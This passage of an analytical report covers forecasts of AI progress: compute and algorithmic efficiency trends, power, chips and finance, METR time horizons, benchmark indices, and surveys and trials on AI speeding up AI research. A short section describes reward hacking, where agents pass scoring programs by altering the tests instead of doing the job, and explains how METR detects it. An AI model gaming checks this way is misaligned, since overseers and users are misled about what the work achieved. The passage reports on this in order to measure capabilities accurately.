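The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this estimate with two similar figures, including a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

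Researchers mostly estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in one of two ways. Some choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the lowest training compute among them fell. Few models reach any one level, so the results are noisy, and at least one estimate was a 30,000-fold fall per year. Others fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. This uses more of the data but depends on assumptions. For example, a paper that Ho co-wrote assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

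Newer estimates of algorithmic progress disagree even more, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and includes better data and all stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* concerns developers trying to reach a level someone else has already reached.

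Catching up is easier because a follower can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. But distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so a forecaster of the best model in the world should not use the figure of 60. That figure is more relevant to how soon a poorly equipped group could train a model with a dangerous ability that frontier models already have.

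With compute growing 4.5 times a year, the choice of estimate has a huge effect:

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 7.2 times | 2,700 times |
| 3 times | 13.5 times | 33,000 times |
| 10 times | 45 times | 4.1 million times |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,500, which is more than computing power itself contributes in four years.

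Multiplying the two growth rates also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper Ho discusses, compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continues, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. A company that raised its compute 4.5 times a year would then measure an efficiency gain over the LSTM of almost 1.9 times a year, even if its researchers invented nothing.

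The paper estimated that all the innovations it covered produced a combined efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year at a scale of 10^23 operations. Most of that came from the switch to transformers and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the estimate is a long extrapolation. If it is right, though, algorithmic progress will slow whenever growth in compute slows, and the 33,000 figure will be too high whenever one of its factors falls short.

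Ho doubts that scale explains everything. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks do not look very different. Ho suspects that much of the difference lies in the data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than methods that pay off only at larger scale. (AI systems that do research could also find better methods faster, a possibility that none of these historical rates includes.)

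### The falling price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The similarity to the 13.5 above is a coincidence.

One study tracked the lowest price of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics and 7 to 10 a year on game-based puzzles. They fell fastest when a score was new, by a factor of 75 a year, but the rate slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

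Effective compute measures what goes into building the best model, while the price of a score is what a customer pays to run whichever existing model is good enough. That price can fall because someone trains a smaller model to do the same job, chips improve, or competition forces a company to accept a lower profit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates these causes. It found that prices for a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but only by a factor of about 3 when it looked at open models alone, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. Nils H. Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so subsidies may explain some of the decline.

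The price of reaching a given score can fall while computing power gets more expensive. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI. The 13-fold decline in price is weak evidence about what the next frontier model will do, but much better evidence about how many people will be able to afford an ability a year or two after it first appears.

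### Electric power

Only the largest power plants produce enough electricity for a 10-gigawatt training run. Epoch AI conceded that developers might be unable to arrange a supply of more than a few gigawatts by 2030.

Its main reply was that companies can divide a training run among several data centers, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, so no single place has to supply all the power. They can also build solar panels with batteries, or gas generators that do not need a grid connection. Progress since then has made this believable. Companies can now build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

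Developers can also afford expensive electricity. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An owner who has spent that much on the building and its chips would rather pay high power prices than leave them idle.

National and world electricity supplies are a looser constraint, though the projections are rough. Epoch AI's main projection is that AI will use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030. A second calculation starts from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and doubles it every year. It gives 640 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 2.4%, but seven doublings should give 1,280, or nearly 5%.

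### Chips and memory

So far, the leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the chip industry has increased production, by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The total was probably still under half with the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included.

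You works through what happens when that room runs out. If two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, they have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. From then on, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that, You still expects progress to continue, because companies would keep adding chips at a steady rate and each generation would be better than the last.

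Memory chips are already scarce. The market research firm IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects shipments of phones and personal computers to fall about 14% in 2026. AI companies have so far obtained memory by outbidding phone makers, but this will stop working if too little memory is left to buy.

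The best reply to both worries is that demand gives manufacturers a strong reason to expand. According to Epoch AI, demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, and the capacity to serve them three- to fourfold. Production can also rise quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second. For comparison, all the AI chips ever sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents.

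### Human-written text

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of public text written by people is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. This limit could matter by 2030, because a training run of 10^29 operations would need roughly 580 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who use more text per parameter would need more tokens for the same run.

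Epoch AI concluded that training data would not run out before 2030, even though human writing might. Images, video and audio might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, but it is unclear how much they would improve the abilities that customers pay for. Models can also generate their own training data. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. To train R1 with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems with checkable answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens.

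Like reinforcement learning, synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer. Elsewhere, a developer has to rely on another model's judgment, and a model may have trouble generating examples of something it cannot yet do. A shortage of text would probably not stop the growth in compute, but it could therefore make progress more uneven across subjects.

### The length of a training run

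Developers can also increase training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At some point this becomes self-defeating, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

Suppose a run has to finish on a given date and lasts L years, and technology improves by a factor of e^g each year. If the developer keeps the technology available at the start, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

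L × e^(−gL)

A longer run raises the first factor but lowers the second, because it has to start earlier. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses improvement rates of 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times a year for chips, which multiply to 4.05. Then g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is 12/1.4, or 8.6 months. An 18-month run would accomplish hardly more than a 3-month run that started 15 months later. With Ho's guess of 10 times a year for algorithms, the best length falls to 4.6 months.

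If the trend continued, training runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from a factor of 5 to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. They may already be doing so, since reports in 2025 suggested that frontier runs had settled at around two months.

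### Finance

Buying more chips requires continued investment, which Epoch AI regarded as the largest uncertainty in its projection. In the fall of 2026, a drop in technology stocks gave some reason to doubt that this investment would continue. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5 and closed about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) describes investors who doubted AI's financing and returns, and who feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

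Companies increasingly borrow to pay for data centers, which makes share prices matter more than when they pay out of profits. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Late in November, the Bank of England warned that such borrowing was increasing risks in the global financial system and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company then fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer.

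Customers are paying for AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter. Hardly any company of that size has grown so fast.

Anthropic's spending plans depend heavily on continued revenue growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At $17 billion a quarter, covering those commitments would take 13 years of revenue. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and if it kept growing that fast every quarter, cumulative revenue would pass $895 billion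 within two years. But growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and Anthropic went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million.

If training budgets stopped growing, AI progress would slow a great deal but not stop. Compute would then grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, by a factor of 1.49 a year. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, effective compute would grow about 400 times in four years, or less if algorithmic gains depend on scale, compared with 33,000 times on the current trend. The slowdown would also be delayed, because a large data center takes about two years to build. If investors lost confidence at the end of 2026, developers would feel most of the shortage from late 2028 onward.

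## Measured trends in what AI systems can do

Researchers need a long record of what finished models could do if they want to forecast abilities as well as inputs. Single benchmarks rarely provide one because they can saturate within months of the first useful scores.

Two measures avoid this problem. METR's time horizon places every model on a scale of human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks.

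### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks only require looking up a fact, and the longest take a skilled person up to 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a success criterion that a program can check.

METR then pays people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Because the contractors are new to each project, METR compares their times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, who would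 be slower than someone who already knew the code.

Next, METR gives the model its tools and has it attempt each task six times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time in minutes, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the log-odds). A stronger model has a higher a, and the log-odds fall by b each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% time horizon is the task length t at which b × log₂(t) equals a.

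Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and a slope b of 0.6. An 80% chance of success corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. To reach those odds, the task length has to be halved 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 times, and 120 minutes divided by 2^2.3 is about 24 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less.

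METR first measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR does not report a 99% time horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A model's time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take human experts. Models usually finish much faster when they succeed. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated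 attempts at a task all had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest.

### The trend and the end of the scale

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date.

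METR revised the collection in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. With the new tasks, time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. Since 2024 they had doubled every 89 days. The rate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their earlier scores. (METR rounds this to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.)

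| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra and the others from the January revision. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is very wide because few tasks were long enough to make the model fail most of the time. METR needs enough of those tasks, as well as enough that the model usually solves, to locate the 50% point. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges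 that the original measurements relied mostly on tasks of eight hours or less.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It did not publish time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR has limited staff and sometimes skips models, so a missing score does not prove that a model exceeded the range its tasks could measure. But from about this point, METR could use the old tasks to establish only that the best models had time horizons longer than a working day.

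For their November 20 update, Kinniment and colleagues used a new collection with much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported, citing an article in The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Extending the trend to a month of work

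A working month is about 167 hours. To reach that from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon has to double about 3.8 times. At 131 days per doubling, this takes just over 16 months, until June 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes almost 27 months, until spring 2028. METR's unrounded figure of 196 days would give February 2028.

The projected date depends as much on the starting point as on the rate. If Claude Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 66 hours, the top of its interval, the faster trend would have reached a working month in July 2026. If it was 5.3 hours, the date would be November 2027.

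The November update favors the faster rate. A trend that started at 12 hours and doubled every 131 days would have passed 40 hours in September 2026, while the seven-month trend would take until February 2027. Starting from 40 hours in November and doubling every 3.6 months, the trend reaches a working month around the beginning of July 2027, close to the first estimate. But the old and new task collections may not be on exactly the same scale, so this agreement could be partly luck.

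All these dates are for 50% success. With the slope from the example above, 80% success on month-long tasks would come 2.3 doublings later, in April 2028 if each doubling takes 131 days.

Cotra doubts that the unit will still be meaningful for tasks that long. A person fixing one bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, so several people could not usefully split an hour of that work. A month-long software project can usually be split into pieces, and a team often finishes it sooner than one person could. Cotra compares such projects to an elementary school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

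If long projects could be split entirely into shorter tasks, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. Measured time horizons would then rise sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more plans and records than a human team would. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need. That would lower the apparent difficulty of work that splits up easily, but leave a hard mathematical conjecture near the top of the scale.

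### Combining many benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not need anyone to time people. Its statistical model, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe, predicts the score of a given AI model on a given benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores at once. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Researchers can therefore compare two models that share no benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks used to test them.

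On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 23% and GPT-5 88%. On one with the same slope but a difficulty of 0, they should score 99.2% and 99.96%. The scores barely differ on the easier benchmark because it is saturated.

The zero point is arbitrarily set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test, so only differences are meaningful. The published index uses larger numbers, and its scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Anthropic has its own internal capability index, which matters for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

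Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was close to a straight line even though the fit uses no dates. To give the units a meaning, they compared capabilities with METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Converting capability scores to time horizons gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own figures. A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months. The researchers fitted the conversion to METR's data, so the two were expected to agree on task length. The steady rise in capability is better evidence because it comes mostly from other tests.

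A single number per model leaves out many differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since almost every model fails them and their scores contain little information.

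Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *BRIDGE*. They estimated each task's difficulty only from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with METR's human times. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and people took 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty. They used this relationship to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed, and found that time horizons doubled about every six months, which is closer to METR's long-run rate than to its recent one. Calling this independent validation, as they do, is too generous because they calibrated their scale on METR's tasks and timings. Their evidence does support METR's basic assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

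### Has progress sped up?

A shorter recent doubling time might reflect a real change or only the choice of starting year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests for a real change on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the machine learning benchmark WeirdML.

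Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each. One was a straight line, another consisted of separate lines for reasoning models and for other models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The remaining five allowed progress to speed up continuously, by degrees that ranged from slight to a hyperbola. (On the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line already means steady exponential growth.)

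Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past data. It fitted each curve to the early data only, measured the curve's errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average error over the next six months.

On three measures, a single straight line predicted badly, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best and there was no sign of acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which might explain the result. A shortage of data might also explain it, because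 the WeirdML record begins only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of growth in reinforcement learning and in the computing power used to produce answers, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

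The shape of the curve matters more to a forecaster than the finding that something changed. If reasoning models moved progress onto a new steady line, the right doubling time to extend is about 131 days. If growth is still speeding up, a forecast of June 2027 for month-long tasks is too late. Epoch AI could not determine which is happening, because several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines.

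Progress could also slow down. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training budgets, so developers could expand it much faster than total training compute. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November update shows no slowdown yet.

### Uncertain human times and changing tasks

When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the others. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in the whole collection lack valid human timings. The measured time horizons of the strongest models therefore depend most on the long tasks, where the human data is weakest.

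The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only successful attempts, and accounting for the people who failed raised time horizons by 28% to 47%.

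Most of these errors do not change the doubling time, because they affect all models alike. If every human time were double its true value, every time horizon would be doubled too, and the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, though outsiders cannot test for it. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, who would have finished sooner than average contractors. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating growth.

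The choice of tasks has more effect on the trend. When METR replaced its task collection in January 2026, the measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the scores of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's score by 55%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of public data on AI progress, compares seven models that METR measured on both collections. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, which by itself would shorten 165 days to 137. With only seven models, the interval for that ratio runs from just above 1 to 1.4. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between two versions of the task collection would take about 31 models measured on both.

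The software used to run a model somewhat affects its measured time horizon. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 when METR replaced its old software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164.

METR replies that most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals and that the revised task collection is better. METR removed or rewrote confusing tasks, and adding more long tasks nearly halved the ratio of the upper confidence limit to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. This is a fair defense of the exponential pattern, which appeared with both collections, but a weaker defense of any particular doubling time.

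Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they allowed for this, their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, and the time horizons of some models in the 2- to 15-minute range moved outside METR's confidence intervals. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same roughly straight relationship between length and difficulty. If tasks that take between a week and a month were also about equally hard, time horizons would jump without much gain in ability.

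### Clean tasks and messy work

METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, vague goals and results that no program can grade. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when a person judged the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons from very different starting levels, and it expects time horizons to differ by factors of a hundred or more across all economically valuable work.

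In some fields, the time a task takes humans may be the wrong scale for measuring AI capabilities. METR researchers found that it poorly predicted which video-understanding tasks a model could do, and other researchers had the same problem with a broad set of economic tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work to calculate the length of real research tasks that their models complete with 80% success. Estimates for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted into time horizons, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also gives a ratio of 133, but it compares the highest estimate for any model, 26.7 hours in September, with OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. The first two ratios are fairer because they compare estimates for the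 same models.

Critics reply that the index may be the wrong basis for comparison, and that some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to fulfill. Failing an impossible request is weak evidence about a model's ability, and benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. These points could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33.

A constant gap would delay the forecasts without overturning them. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, time horizons on real work would trail those on benchmarks by 22 months if both grew at the same rate. Naam's more serious claim is that time horizons on real work are growing more slowly. OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, but four months of data from one company is limited evidence.

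METR has started to measure less tidy work. Its November update included judgment tasks, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the change and was not surprised by the result. Because METR has only begun to collect these scores, they show where models are weak now but not yet how quickly the weakness is shrinking.

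### Successes that should not count

An agent can pass a scoring program without doing the job, for example by altering the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious attempt before deciding whether to change the score. In the January revision, METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on.

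Cheating that reviewers miss makes the estimated time horizon too long. But counting detected cheating as failure can make the estimate too short, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Broken tasks and limits on output length also cause failures unrelated to ability. For a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which had only 19 long software tasks to attempt, the scoring of a few such cases could shift the estimate noticeably.

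### Gaps in the public record

Costa set out to forecast capabilities from training compute and ended up writing an audit of why the public data would not allow it. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies had kept the compute secret for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon on the current scale. (METR had measured a few open models, such as DeepSeek-V3, with its older tasks.)

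Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR's time-horizon program. These results share tasks, human timings and scoring methods, so a mistake in any of these would affect them all. They are therefore much weaker confirmation than 52 results from separate programs would be.

The proportion partly reflects how Costa chose the sample, since Costa was looking for time horizons. Epoch AI's index draws on many other benchmarks and also shows rapid progress that sped up with reasoning models. A trend over calendar time, such as the one that leads to June 2027, doesn't require compute figures.

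The missing data matters most if growth in spending and computing power changes. Extrapolating a calendar trend assumes that both will keep growing as they did while the trend was recorded. If investors cut training budgets, forecasters would need to know how strongly time horizons depend on compute, and they have public data on only seven systems to estimate this.

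## Studies of AI speeding up AI research inside companies

People did nearly all the research behind the capability trends of 2019 to 2025. If AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, progress could be faster than those trends even if spending and chip production grow no faster than before. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate.

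Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from experiments on programmers, surveys of employees, counts of code and, since November 2026, an outside study of one company's confidential records. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because the studies measure different things. For example, a programmer can write code much faster without AI itself improving much faster.

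### Two trials with software developers

METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and people working on code they already knew well, so it is weak evidence about AI companies in late 2026. The mistaken belief is the more lasting finding, because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

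METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. The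 timings also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

The first trial already had some of this bias. A participant says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the 19% figure may have been somewhat too pessimistic even for its time.

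METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay or giving all participants the same fixed tasks. But finding a control group gets harder as AI tools improve, so these experiments give the weakest evidence when a large effect is most likely.

### What employees report

Surveys avoid that problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Both estimates can be true, because someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts but may have needed only one.

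METR also asked the same question about different dates. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 falls within METR's original trial, in which AI slowed people down. The trial covered different people and work, but the contrast is a reason to discount all of these estimates. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

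Anthropic employees report much larger gains. Their estimates of how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. In a March 2026 company survey, the median respondent said output had risen to four times its old level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November, staff were informally reporting about twelvefold gains from internal models.

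METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in its February risk report and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside group should interview employees, preferably those who understand the different meanings of "speed-up".

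In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models were making the company's work only 15% to 20% faster overall. At about the same time, many employees believed that their own productivity had doubled. They may have overestimated, but they were also estimating their own output, while Amodei was estimating the whole company's progress.

### From lines of code to better models

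Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated how much faster research would be if the extra code were as good as the old code.

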